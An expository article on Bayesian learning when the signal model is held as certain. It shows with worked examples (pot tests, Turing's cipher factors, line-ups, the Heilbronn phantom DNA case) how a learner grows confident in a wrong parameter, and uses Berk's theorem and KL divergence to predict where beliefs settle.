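# Bayesian learning with a signal model that is never doubted: growing confidence in the wrong parameter while the data fit less and less

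## Learning a parameter when the signal model is taken as certain

Bayesian learning is a method of revising beliefs using data. The learner starts with probabilities for the possible answers to a question, then shifts probability towards the answers that made the observed data more likely. Statisticians use it to estimate unknown quantities, economic theorists use it as their standard model of how people form expectations, and many philosophers of science treat it as an account of rational belief in general.

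Bayesian learning needs a belief about an unknown parameter and a signal model, which gives the probability of the data for each possible value of the parameter. Textbooks usually let the data change the belief but treat the signal model as certain. If the model is wrong, a learner can become almost certain of one value while the data look less and less like anything the model would produce under any value. Someone who sees only the final probability can't tell that this has happened.

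### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose an archaeologist digs up a Roman-era pot in Britain and wants to know whether it was made there or brought from Italy. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine a laboratory test for a trace element in British clay. The test is wrong 30% of the time, so the archaeologist runs it many times. The pot's origin is the *parameter*, the unknown quantity the learner wants to know. It is written θ and has the value A for Britain or B for Italy. Each test result is a *signal*, "a" if positive and "b" if negative. The *signal model* is the assumed rule giving the probability of each signal for each value of the parameter, and here it fits in a small table.

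| | signal "a" | signal "b" |
|---|---|---|
| θ = A (Britain) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| θ = B (Italy) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The *prior* is the learner's belief about θ before any test, say one half for each origin. The *likelihood* of a parameter value is the probability of the observed signals if that value were the true one. The *posterior* is the belief after the data, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(A | data) = P(A) · P(data | A) / [P(A) · P(data | A) + P(B) · P(data | B)]

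One positive result raises the probability of Britain from 0.5 to 0.7. If the tests are independent given the origin, the likelihood of several results is the product of their separate likelihoods. A second positive result then raises the probability to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, works out the general case. Write q for the precision of the signal (0.7 here), p for the prior probability of A, and n for the number of "a" signals among the first t. Then

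P(A | data) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p) · ((1 − q)/q)^(2n − t)]

The posterior depends on the data only through 2n − t, the lead of "a" signals over "b" signals. So, starting from even odds, four positives and no negatives give the same posterior as 52 positives and 48 negatives, about 0.97. A useless test would also produce roughly a 52–48 split, but the formula gives that possibility no weight because it takes the signal model as certain.

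### Adding up evidence in log-odds

Bayes' rule is simpler to apply with odds, the ratio of the probability of A to the probability of B, because the denominator cancels. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods. Turing (2015) calls this the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper published decades later. Because a codebreaker may have thousands of these factors to multiply, Turing adds their logarithms instead. His unit is the deciban, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so 10 decibans means odds of 10 to 1 and 20 means 100 to 1.

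For independent signals the rule is then

log-odds after the signal = log-odds before it + log [P(signal | A) / P(signal | B)]

In the pot example, each positive adds 3.7 decibans in favour of Britain and each negative subtracts 3.7. The two amounts can differ. Gunn and colleagues also model police line-ups, using experimental estimates that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. With these estimates, an identification adds 5.9 decibans in favour of guilt, while a failure to identify subtracts only 2.6.

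In general, the amounts are fixed in advance, so the hundredth positive test adds exactly as much as the first, whatever the results in between.

### An open belief and a closed one

The archaeologist has an open mind about where the pot came from, but she is certain that the test is right 70% of the time, on every run and for every pot. No result can change her belief about the test, because her calculation treats the 70% as fixed.

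Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, give their learner both a prior over the parameter and a separate belief about how often each signal would occur at each parameter value. The standard model in economics is the special case in which this second belief puts all its weight on a single frequency for each signal at each parameter value. Such a learner is *dogmatic*, meaning that she gives probability zero to every signal model but one, however open her belief about the parameter. Two people who disagree about where the pot came from can be equally dogmatic about the test. Someone who is nearly sure the pot came from Britain is not dogmatic in this sense if she is unsure how good the test is.

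Nobody has to actually hold this certainty. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, distinguish the working scientist, who knows that the model is an approximation, from the idealised Bayesian agent that the scientist's software approximates. That agent is certain that some value of θ is the complete truth. The posterior reflects the agent's certainty even when the scientist has many doubts.

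### Why a zero stays a zero

Let H be any hypothesis with prior probability zero, and D any data to which the learner gives positive probability. Then

P(H | D) = P(H) · P(D | H) / P(D) = 0 · P(D | H) / P(D) = 0

If the prior gives a hypothesis H probability zero, the posterior does too, however well H would have explained the data. Since each posterior serves as the prior for the next signal, the probability stays zero after every later update. The prior's *support* is the set of possibilities to which it gives some weight, and updating can move weight around inside the support but cannot add anything to it. (For a continuous quantity, every single value has probability zero, so the true value is in the support if every small interval around it gets some weight.) As Gelman and Shalizi put it, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known."

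Unlike zero, a probability of one in a million is a finite distance from even odds, at about −60 decibans. If the archaeologist began with that probability for Britain, a lead of seventeen positives would bring her past even odds. Zero corresponds to minus infinity decibans, and as Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes, no finite amount of evidence covers an infinite distance.

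Turing gives an example of how quickly evidence can overcome a small prior. Three intercepted messages all have V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th. Turing guesses that the chance of a cipher having a rule to that effect is about 1 in 5,000,000, or −67 decibans. Without such a rule, a given pair of letters would appear in a given place once in 676 times, so each message adds 28.3 decibans. Three messages bring the odds to about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. If Turing had set the prior to zero, no number of such messages would have raised it.

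### Cromwell's rule, and how people break it without noticing

The statistician Dennis Lindley named the obvious precaution Cromwell's rule. As Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* words it, the rule forbids a probability of 1 for anything logic cannot prove and a probability of 0 for anything logic cannot refute. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible" that it might be mistaken. Lindley's example is the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. A probability of one in a million is enough for evidence to change your mind, but if you start at zero, even an army of astronauts carrying samples of the cheese could not convince you.

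Few people would object to applying the rule to hypotheses they have thought of, but the zero is usually in an assumption nobody wrote down, and standard notation makes such an assumption easy to omit. The draft chapter *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, conditions every probability on background information X. In one example, X is that a box of widgets came either from a machine that makes one defective widget in six or from a machine that makes one in three. Given X, a third kind of machine has probability zero. Most authors leave X out of their formulas, so the formulas don't show that other possibilities have been excluded.

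The calculation also gives no warning when the results fit the signal model badly. If the archaeologist thought the test infallible, one positive and one negative on the same pot would make P(D) zero, and Bayes' rule could not be applied. With a precision of 0.7, every finite run of results has positive probability under both origins, so the rule always returns an answer. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that the learner attributes any strange frequency to sampling variation, however large the sample.

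A few assumptions account for most of the hidden zeros. The first to suspect is known precision. In the pot story, Gunn and colleagues suppose that some manufacturers added the trace element during production, so that their pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The table above gives such manufacturers probability zero, and under it a run of positives can only strengthen the case for Britain. (If 1% of pots come from them, confidence peaks after five straight positives and then falls back.)

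The next assumption is independence, which Gunn and colleagues describe as "often made in good faith." If thirteen witnesses all identify the same suspect and each identification adds 5.9 decibans, even prior odds become odds of roughly fifty million to one on guilt. But if the suspect was the only person in the line-up who resembled the description, every witness was likely to choose him whether he was guilty or not, and each identification should have added about zero. Turing states the assumption each time he uses it. When he scores a cipher key letter by letter, he remarks that treating the letters as independent is "not quite correct, but is a useful approximation." The approximation is inexact because, if the key under test is wrong, some other single key produced all the letters, so each letter carries a little information about the rest. Jaynes adds that independence is a property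 of the probabilities a person assigns, and that a scientist may treat two events as independent because he hasn't discovered the causal link between them. So knowing of no connection between pieces of evidence is a weak reason to multiply their likelihood ratios.

The assumption that the source is stable is easier to overlook. Using one table for every signal rules out the possibility that a laboratory changes its reagents halfway through. Exchangeability, a slightly weaker assumption, requires only that the order of the observations carry no information, but it also excludes drift. In a 2000 comment reproduced in Error Statistics' *Philosophy of Statistics* (2012), John Nelder objected to Lindley that one can assume exchangeability when combining data sets even when the data strongly suggest that it is false. One can therefore be "coherent and wrong", he wrote, meaning that one can follow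 the laws of probability and still be mistaken about the world.

People probably question the direction of a signal less than any other assumption about it. As long as q is above one half, "a" is always evidence for A. Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether this assumption is safe. For example, a university president might hear that journal A publishes only exceptional work, and then consider a candidate for promotion who has three papers in it. Two more papers there would strengthen the case, but two thousand more would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal. Similarly, nuclear residue at three sites in a country suggests a covert weapons programme, but residue everywhere suggests a faulty detector.

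### Listing what a model excludes

Cases like these suggest a procedure that takes a few minutes with pencil and paper.

1. Write down the probability of a whole sequence of signals for each parameter value, not just of one signal. For the pot, with n positives in t tests, this is 0.7ⁿ · 0.3ᵗ⁻ⁿ if the origin is Britain, and the same with the numbers swapped if it is Italy.
2. Mark everything in the expression that has a fixed value or a fixed form and no prior of its own. The 0.7 is a fixed precision. Plain multiplication means independence, and using the same factors throughout means a stable source. The placing of 0.7 against "a" under Britain settles the direction.
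3. For each mark, describe one concrete way in which the world could be otherwise, and check whether any parameter value in the support would reproduce it. If none does, its prior probability is zero.
4. Imagine absurdly extreme data, like the two thousand publications. If a sensible person would start to doubt the description of the signal while the formula only becomes more confident, there is an exclusion that the earlier steps missed.

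A list of hypotheses will never be complete. After the calculation about V and G, Turing calls his own argument "to some extent fallacious" because it allows only a fixed pair of letters or pure chance. He names four alternatives, such as a pair that changes daily, and concedes that the possibilities are endless. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis does not solve the problem. Gelman and Shalizi point out that it would need its own likelihood and that including it would generally change the posterior substantially.

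### Dogmatic is not the same as misspecified

A learner can be dogmatic about a model whether or not the model is right. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) calls a model correctly specified if the true distribution of the data is among the signal distributions the model allows, one for each parameter value, and *misspecified* if it isn't. Someone who thinks a coin must land heads 25%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the time has a misspecified model if the coin is fair. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) describes misspecified learners as people who learn from data but exclude the true data-generating process from consideration.

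A dogmatic learner with the right signal model will eventually find the true parameter value, as long as her prior gives it some weight and the signals are informative about it. If the test really is 70% accurate, an archaeologist who never doubts this gets to the answer sooner than a colleague who uses some of the data to estimate the accuracy. Esponda and Pouzo point out that when a person's own choices determine what she observes, she can keep false beliefs about situations that never come up, even if her model is correct. Open-mindedness doesn't guarantee a correct model either. A learner who allows any precision between 0.5 and 1, for example, still has a misspecified model if the source drifts.

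The definition also misses one kind of error. Suppose the laboratory has swapped its labels, so that British pots test positive 30% of the time. An archaeologist with a British pot then sees 30% positives, the rate her table gives for Italy. The true distribution is among those she allows, so the data fit perfectly and she becomes certain of the wrong origin. She could not discover this mistake by comparing the test results with the table; she would need a pot of known origin.

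How often models are misspecified depends on the field. Gelman and Shalizi hold that every model used in social science is false, with effects on the conclusions that range from "non-existent to profound." Esponda and Pouzo trace misspecification to biases people don't recognise in themselves and to deliberate simplification. Either way, the posterior doesn't show that the model is misspecified. Two archaeologists might each test a pot ten times and get ten positives, one with a pot from an ordinary kiln and the other with a pot from a manufacturer who added the trace element. Both would compute odds of about 4,800 to 1 in favour of Britain. Those odds are correct for the first pot, but the tests on the second carried no information about its origin, so its odds should still be even.

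## The two-parameter example, signal by signal

After ten straight positives, the two archaeologists had the same odds, which were right for one pot and wrong for the other. More tests would not have separated them, because a dogmatic learner can grow surer of a wrong answer for as long as the signals keep coming. Acemoglu and colleagues and Liang both show this with an abstract version of the pot table that replaces 0.7 with q, a number between one half and one, and 0.3 with 1 − q.

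### The posterior in the long run

As with the pot, if n of the first t signals are "a", the posterior depends only on the lead of "a" over "b". In odds form:

posterior odds for A = prior odds · (q/(1 − q))^(2n − t)

To find the limit, write the lead 2n − t as t times (2n/t − 1):

posterior odds for A = prior odds · [(q/(1 − q))^(2n/t − 1)]^t

As signals accumulate, the share n/t settles at some long-run frequency ρ. If ρ is above one half, the quantity in square brackets settles at a number above 1, and its t-th power grows without limit. The probability of A therefore tends to 1. If ρ is below one half, it tends to 0. (This is a special case of a theorem that the statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966.)

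The derivation does not require ρ to equal q. The learner is sure in advance that the long-run frequency will be either q or 1 − q, yet a frequency of 0.51 or 0.99 eventually makes her as certain of A as a frequency of q would. The frequency affects only how quickly she becomes certain. With q = 0.7, she gains an average of 3.7 · (2ρ − 1) decibans of evidence for A per signal, which is 1.5 if ρ is 0.7 and 0.07 if ρ is 0.51.

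### Nothing but "a"

Liang considers the most extreme sequence, in which every signal is "a". The figures below are for q = 0.7 and an even prior.

| signals, all "a" | odds for A | forecast: chance that the next is "a" | probability of the whole run under the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 69 | 0.694 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 4,800 | 0.6999 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 23 million | 0.7000 | 0.0004 |
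| 100 | 6 × 10³⁶ | 0.7000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The last column falls towards zero while the odds climb. That fall proves little by itself, since a typical sequence of 70 "a" and 30 "b" in one particular order is even less probable. The number of "a" signals is stronger evidence. If A were true, 100 signals should include about 70 "a", with a standard deviation (the usual size of chance variation) of 4.6. The observed 100 is 6.5 standard deviations above that.

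The forecast column is stranger. The learner's predictive probability for "a" is an average of the two rows of her table, weighted by her current belief:

chance that the next signal is "a" = 0.7 · P(A) + 0.3 · P(B)

Whatever the data, this average stays between 0.3 and 0.7. After ten "a" signals it is almost 0.7, and further "a" signals can't push it past that. So after a hundred "a" signals in a row she still expects about three "b" signals in the next ten, and she is surer of this than she was at the start.

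### The running case: a wrong answer from a useless source

In the all-"a" sequence, A might be true. Now suppose that the pot came from Italy, so the true parameter is B, and that the laboratory's reagent has spoiled, so the test comes out positive 55% of the time on any clay. The archaeologist knows none of this and keeps using the table with 0.7 and 0.3. If the positives arrive at exactly their average rate, an archaeologist who starts with an even prior gets these results.

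| signals | "a" signals | odds for A | forecast for "a" | "a" signals expected if A is true | shortfall, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 5.4 | 0.64 | 14 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 55 | 4,800 | 0.70 | 70 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 6 × 10³⁶ | 0.70 | 700 | 10.4 |

After 20 signals, A is modestly ahead, and chance easily explains a count of 11 positives where she expected 14. After 100 signals, the odds are the same as after ten straight positives, because positives outnumber negatives by ten in both cases, but the count is now clearly too low for a British pot. After 1,000 signals, the odds favor A, the false answer, by close to 10³⁷ to 1, although the count is ten standard deviations below what A would lead her to expect. A is ahead only because the count is even further from what B would lead her to expect (250 too many, or 17 standard deviations).

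Individual runs vary around these averages, but the error becomes more likely with more data. B would still be ahead in about 13% of runs after 100 signals from this source, and in fewer than one in a thousand runs after 1,000 signals.

They also make her forecasts worse. Before the first test she gave "a" a probability of 0.5, which is only 0.05 away from the true rate. After 100 tests she gives it 0.7 and is off by 0.15. A learner who put 62.5% on A would forecast correctly, giving "a" a probability of 0.55. But she can't stay at 62.5%, because under the table every signal is evidence about a fixed fact. Each signal therefore moves her belief, and with this source it drifts towards A.

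She would still reach the wrong conclusion if she trusted the test less. If she were certain that its precision was 0.55 instead of 0.7, the signals would fit A perfectly, with no shortfall, but 1,000 of them would still produce odds of about 500 million to 1 for Britain. The 0.7 figure exaggerates her confidence and causes the visible misfit, but the wrong conclusion comes from her assumption that positives are more common for British clay.

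This can happen even when the source is informative. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) constructs a case in which a learner treats one signal as evidence for the wrong value, although it is the signal the true value produces most often. The signal's informativeness drives her posterior probability on the wrong value to one.

A reader who knows that a source is biased can still reach the wrong conclusion by misjudging how biased it is. Liang sets a problem about a news outlet that receives signals with q = 3/4. It passes on every "a", but when it receives a "b" it falsely reports "a" a fraction λ of the time. The reader is certain that λ is one half. For this reader, an "a" report has probability 7/8 under A and 5/8 under B, so it adds 1.5 decibans in favour of A. A "b" report has probability 1/8 under A and 3/8 under B, so it subtracts 4.8. The two balance when about 77%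 of reports are "a". If B is true, the actual share of "a" reports is 1/4 + 3λ/4, which passes 77% once λ exceeds roughly 0.69. If the real λ is 0.65, the reader still learns that B is true, though more slowly than expected, but if it is 0.70, the reader becomes certain of A.

### When the signals favour neither side

The derivation leaves out a long-run frequency of exactly one half. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) works through this case, where the data are fair coin flips, with the same two-value model. The log-odds follow an unbiased random walk, stepping up or down with equal chance, and have no tendency to return to the middle. They almost surely reach arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values infinitely often, so the learner keeps moving between near-certainty in one value and near-certainty in the other, and her belief never settles.

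At any given moment, the learner's confidence will probably be extreme. After 1,000 fair coin flips, one side typically leads by around 32, which with q = 0.7 means odds of several hundred billion to one. In more than three runs out of four, the learner will have odds of at least 4,800 to 1 for one of the two values. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) makes the same point with a fair coin that the learner thinks must land heads either 20% or 80% of the time. She may well become strongly convinced that one value is better, even though both are equally bad.

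### Why the learner never objects

An outsider who saw 55 positives in 100 tests would suspect the test. The archaeologist has the same numbers, and her calculation includes how surprising they are. If the pot is British and the test works, the chance of exactly 55 positives in 100 is about 1 in 1,800. If the pot is Italian and the test works, which is the only alternative in the table, the chance is about 1 in 8.7 million. Bayes' rule compares these two chances. The first is 4,800 times the second, so her odds are 4,800 to 1 that the pot is British.

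A source that emits "a" 55% of the time would produce that count in about 8% of runs, about 150 times as often as A would. But she gave such a source a prior probability of zero, so it never enters her comparison of A and B. Any factor that makes the count improbable under both A and B cancels when she divides one likelihood by the other.

She also never sees a result that her model rules out, so she attributes a shortfall of any size to luck. The shortfall becomes less likely under A as signals accumulate (at 1,000 signals, a count this low would turn up about once in 10²³ tries if A were true), but no finite number of signals makes it impossible. A frequency of 0.55 would have probability zero only in an infinite sequence.

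Acemoglu and colleagues base their criticism of the standard model on this difference between finite and infinite samples. The learner expects the long-run frequency to identify the parameter, because it should be 0.7 under A and 0.3 under B. If the frequency is 0.55, she still identifies A, solely because 0.55 is "infinitely more likely" under A than under B, although its probability in the limit is zero under both. They also object that she never questions the model as the data become less and less consistent with it, when in practice one would expect people to revise a working hypothesis in the face of overwhelming evidence.

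Their third complaint is that the learner's forecast probability of "a" converges to q or 1 − q, while the actual frequency is neither. If she gave some weight to every possible frequency, her forecasts would converge to whatever frequency she observed.

The standard model is meant as a simplification. Economists exclude the odd frequencies because they think them very unlikely, and zero is easier to work with than a very small number. Acemoglu and colleagues accept this kind of simplification only where learners behave the same way under small and zero probabilities, and they show that learners often do not. The running case suggests why, since a prior of one in a million on "the test comes out positive 55% of the time whatever the clay" would have left that hypothesis far less probable than the standard model after 100 signals and far more probable after 1,000.

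### Why a second opinion doesn't help

Starting with different views would do almost nothing to protect a colleague from the same mistake. Suppose he initially gives Britain a one-in-a-million chance. The spoiled test shifts his odds toward Britain by 0.37 decibans per signal on average, so he reaches even odds after about 160 signals and odds of 6 × 10³⁰ to 1 for Britain after 1,000.

The colleague doesn't have to share her opinion of the test, either. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) proves that two learners expect to agree eventually even if each is certain of a different precision, provided both precisions are above one half. Here, someone certain that the precision is 0.6 and someone certain that it is 0.9 will both become certain of Britain. Economists have used results of this kind to argue that people with enough shared experience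 should come to hold the same beliefs. In the running example, they all come to hold the same wrong belief. Their agreement shows that they read "a" in the same direction, which they did before the first test.

Unlike the learner in this example, people in actual disputes often doubt a signal's source to protect what they already think. The 2006 paper gives the example of Iraq before the 2003 war, when people who believed in the weapons of mass destruction presumably read contrary reports from inspectors and journalists as biased.

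### Two thousand papers, and residue everywhere

Acemoglu and colleagues use the example of a university president to show how a sensible person departs from the standard model. She comes from another department and has only the chair's word for a journal's standing. She is enthusiastic when a candidate has 2 extra papers in the journal, but as that number rises to 20, 200 and 2,000, at some point she must start to doubt what the chair told her. Before opening the file, she would have thought 2,000 papers wildly improbable, yet after seeing them she can still change her mind about the journal.

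If she had instead treated each paper as an independent signal with a fixed precision of 0.7, two thousand of them would have given odds of 10⁷³⁶ to 1 that the candidate was outstanding. In the standard model one more "a" always favours A, which is sensible for three or five papers but not for two thousand. The nuclear residue case is similar. If inspectors found residue all over a country, they would wonder whether the instruments were reacting to some other compound or to the local geography, rather than conclude that every building housed a nuclear facility.

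Both cases are thought experiments, and they show only what most readers would agree is sensible. But something much like the residue case has happened, and the people involved took years to become suspicious. From 1993 German police kept finding the same woman's DNA at crime scenes. Time (2009) reported that they had linked her to 40 crimes, including the murder of a policewoman in Heilbronn, and had found her DNA on a cookie, a heroin syringe and a stolen car. Convicted accomplices denied that she existed, no camera had recorded her, and witnesses sometimes said she looked like a man. To anyone who assumed that the DNA on the swabs came from the crime scenes, each new match was further evidence of a busy and elusive criminal.

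The search for the woman ended when investigators trying to identify a burned corpse tested fingerprints on a male asylum seeker's old application form and found her DNA. They considered this impossible, so they repeated the test with a different swab and did not find the DNA again. It had probably come from a worker at the factory that supplied the cotton swabs. When Time published its story, forensic analysts had not yet found contamination in unused swabs, but by May 2009 Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, was treating the matter as settled. PTB's *16 Years of Following False Clues* reports that the case took nearly 20,000 working hours and cost around 25 million euros. The police had fitted surprising results from forty crime scenes into their account one at a time, and they checked the swabs only after a single result that the account could not explain.

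Some institutions have built this suspicion into their rules in advance. Gunn and colleagues cite an ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin unanimously condemned them to death. The Talmud's stated reason was procedural: the court had to put off sentence until the next day in the hope of finding something in the defendant's favour. Gunn and colleagues argue that the rule also makes statistical sense, because complete agreement among 23 judges may indicate a biased trial.

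Psychologists have been running the two-parameter example in the laboratory since the 1960s. In a typical experiment, one bag holds 60% red chips and 40% blue, and another holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag, draws chips from it one at a time, and asks the participant how likely it is to be the mostly red one. Participants consistently adjust their estimates less than Bayes' rule with q = 0.6 requires, and researchers have usually counted this as an error of reasoning. *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism* (Corner, Harris and Hahn, 2010) suggests that participants may not believe the draws are random. They would often have been right, since experimenters in the classic studies frequently chose the chips by touch. Simulated participants with this kind of distrust adjust their estimates too little, as real ones do. Distrust is therefore a possible explanation,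 but not an established one, because people who multiply badly, or who dislike giving answers near 0 or 100%, would also seem too cautious.

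## Working out where the belief will settle

The archaeologist became certain of A because a source that emits "a" 55% of the time is closer to a 70% source than to a 30% one. This is easy to see because her table is symmetric. Other tables are harder to judge, and the difference between the percentages can be misleading. Bayes' rule implies its own measure of closeness. Someone who knows how the signals really arise can use that measure to work out, before a dogmatic learner sees any data, what she will come to believe and roughly how soon.

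### Measuring how far each value is from the truth

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average log-likelihood per signal that a forecaster loses by using one distribution when another generates the data. Write p(x) for the true probability of signal x, and p_θ(x) for its probability under the parameter value θ. The divergence of θ from the truth is then

D(θ) = Σ p(x) · ln [p(x) / p_θ(x)]

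where the sum runs over all possible signals and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if θ gives probability zero to a signal that actually occurs. It isn't a distance in the everyday sense, because, as Esponda and Pouzo point out, swapping the two distributions generally changes the answer.

To predict where a belief will settle, write down the true distribution, compute the divergence of each value in the support, and find the smallest. For the spoiled test this gives

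D(A) = 0.55 · ln(0.55/0.7) + 0.45 · ln(0.45/0.3) ≈ 0.050

D(B) = 0.55 · ln(0.55/0.3) + 0.45 · ln(0.45/0.7) ≈ 0.135

so A is the *best-fitting parameter*. The method works just as well for longer lists. For the person who thinks a fair coin must land heads 25%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the time, the divergences are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, and the belief will settle on 60%.

The true distribution is usually unknown, but the observed frequencies can be used in its place. In *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) show that the value with the smallest divergence from the observed frequencies is also the value that makes the data most likely. So a learner who replaces Bayes' rule with maximum-likelihood estimation gains nothing if she keeps the same signal model. Esponda and Pouzo credit the econometrician Halbert White with proving in 1982 that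 the maximum-likelihood estimate settles on the same best-fitting value.

### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that the posterior eventually concentrates on the best-fitting values in the prior's support, whether or not any of them is true. For a finite list of values, the conditions are mild. The signals must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) adds that every divergence should be finite, a single value should have the smallest divergence, and the prior should give every value positive probability. Under these conditions, the posterior probability of the best-fitting value tends to 1.

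With two values, the proof takes only a few lines. After t signals,

log-odds for A = prior log-odds + Σ ln [p_A(xᵢ) / p_B(xᵢ)]

where the sum now runs over the signals x₁ to xₜ. Because they are independent draws from the same source, the law of large numbers applies, and the average of the added terms approaches its expected value under the true distribution. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) inside the logarithm splits that expected value in two:

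Σ p(x) · ln [p_A(x) / p_B(x)] = Σ p(x) · ln [p(x) / p_B(x)] − Σ p(x) · ln [p(x) / p_A(x)] = D(B) − D(A)

So for large t the log-odds are roughly t · [D(B) − D(A)] plus a fixed prior term. If A has the smaller divergence, the log-odds grow without limit. This holds even if neither A nor B is true, since the true distribution enters only through the averages.

A continuous parameter needs more care because many slightly worse values might together outweigh the best one. Esponda and Pouzo assume that the set of values is closed and bounded, that the likelihood changes continuously with θ and stays within certain bounds of the true density, and that the prior density stays above some positive constant. Under these assumptions, the posterior probability of any closed set of values that excludes the best-fitting ones shrinks roughly like e^(−gt), where g is the gap between the smallest divergence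 in the set and the smallest divergence overall.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the learner thinks that its chance of heads is between 60% and 90%. Her posterior concentrates near 60% and becomes very narrow, but it excludes the true value of 50%. The divergence at 65% is 0.047, which is 0.027 more than at 60%. After 1,000 flips, she will typically assign a probability of less than one in a hundred billion to the chance of heads being above 65%.

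### Confidence and misfit grow at different rates

The proof uses only the difference between the two divergences, which determines how fast confidence in the best-fitting value grows. The growth of the misfit depends on the smaller divergence alone. The likelihood of any value θ, relative to that of the true distribution, shrinks roughly like e^(−t·D(θ)), so even the best-fitting value does worse against the truth as signals accumulate, unless its divergence is zero.

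Either rate can be large while the other is small. In an example from Liang, the learner considers only two shares of "a" signals, 4/5 (A) and 1/2 (B), while the true share is 2/3. The divergences are 0.049 and 0.057, so A fits slightly better. The lecture notes print 0.021 and 0.025, the same quantities in base-10 logarithms. The base doesn't affect which is smaller, but it matters when converting the divergences into odds. The table below compares this example with the pot table for several true shares of "a". It assumes an even prior and signals that arrive at exactly their average rate.

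| allowed shares of "a" | true share | misfit rate (smaller divergence) | confidence rate (difference) | signals needed for odds of 100 to 1 | misfit by then, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.339 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.116 | 0.678 | 7 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.023 | 0.169 | 27 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.085 | 54 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.079 | 0.017 | 272 | 6.8 |
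| 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.049 | 0.008 | 580 | 8.0 |

When the manufacturers have added the trace element to their pots, the true share is 0.90, and the archaeologist reaches odds of 100 to 1 after seven tests, with no reasonable grounds to question the fit. With the spoiled reagent, it takes about 54 tests. The count is then 2.4 standard deviations too low for a British pot, which would happen by chance in one or two runs out of a hundred. She might overlook this if she were busy. In Liang's example, the misfit rate is almost the same as with the spoiled reagent, but confidence builds about a tenth as fast. By the time the odds reach 100 to 1, the data are eight standard deviations away from both values, and the model is plainly wrong.

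The ratio of the two rates determines which comes first. When the odds for the best-fitting value reach K to 1, the true distribution makes the data more likely than that value does by a factor of about K raised to the power

smaller divergence / difference between the divergences

With the spoiled reagent this power is 0.6, so at odds of 100 to 1 the truth fits the data better than A by a factor of about 15. In Liang's example the power is 6.2, and the factor is about two trillion. High confidence after a few signals is therefore weak evidence that the model fits, since a large gap between two bad values will also produce it. If the same odds took hundreds of signals to reach, any misfit has had time to become visible, and it would be careless not to check for it.

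These figures describe an average run, and the odds in a particular run can be very different. In Liang's example each "a" adds 0.47 to the log-odds for A and each "b" subtracts 0.92, so the log-odds stay level when 66.1% of the signals are "a". The true share is barely higher, at 66.7%. After 580 signals the log-odds average 4.6, but their standard deviation is about 16. B is ahead in nearly four runs out of ten, and in most of those it is ahead by more than 100 to 1. It takes about 37,000 signals before B leads in fewer than 1% of runs. The misfit varies much less. After 580 signals the data are eight standard deviations from what A predicts, give or take about one, in almost every run. The fit is therefore a far more dependable guide than the odds to whether this learner can be trusted.

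### When two values fit equally well

If several values tie for the smallest divergence, Berk's theorem implies only that the belief will concentrate on those values as a group. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a coin is fair, but the learner is certain that it lands heads either 1/4 or 3/4 of the time. Each head multiplies her odds for 3/4 by three and each tail divides them by three, so her belief never settles, just as with the pot table when half the signals are "a". Berk had already given a similar example to show that the posterior need not converge in any sense.

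The swings also get longer. After 10,000 flips, one side typically leads by about 100, which means odds of around 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1. There is then about an even chance that the lead will last for more than 20,000 further flips. Anyone watching during that stretch would think the belief had settled for good. Exact ties are unusual in practice, but a near tie behaves the same way for a long time, which is why the belief in Liang's example takes tens of thousands of signals to settle.

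Those two values make different forecasts that happen to be equally bad. Another kind of tie arises when different values give the signals the same distribution. If there are finitely many such values, the data can't change their odds relative to one another from those in the prior. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that with a continuum of such values, updating by Bayes' rule still favors some over others, for a reason that has little to do with the evidence.

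In Jin's main example, a worker tries to explain why her career never took off. Her results depend on her ability q and her circumstances c, and two explanations fit the data perfectly. Either her ability is zero and her circumstances can be anything, or both equal a particular number d and cancel out. On a graph of q against c, the first explanation is a line and the second is a point. After t observations, the posterior is spread over all the values that fit nearly perfectly. Around the line, these values form a strip whose width shrinks like 1/√t. Around the point, they form a disc whose radius shrinks like 1/√t, so its area shrinks like 1/t. The strip's area therefore shrinks more slowly, and the odds in favour of zero ability grow like √t.

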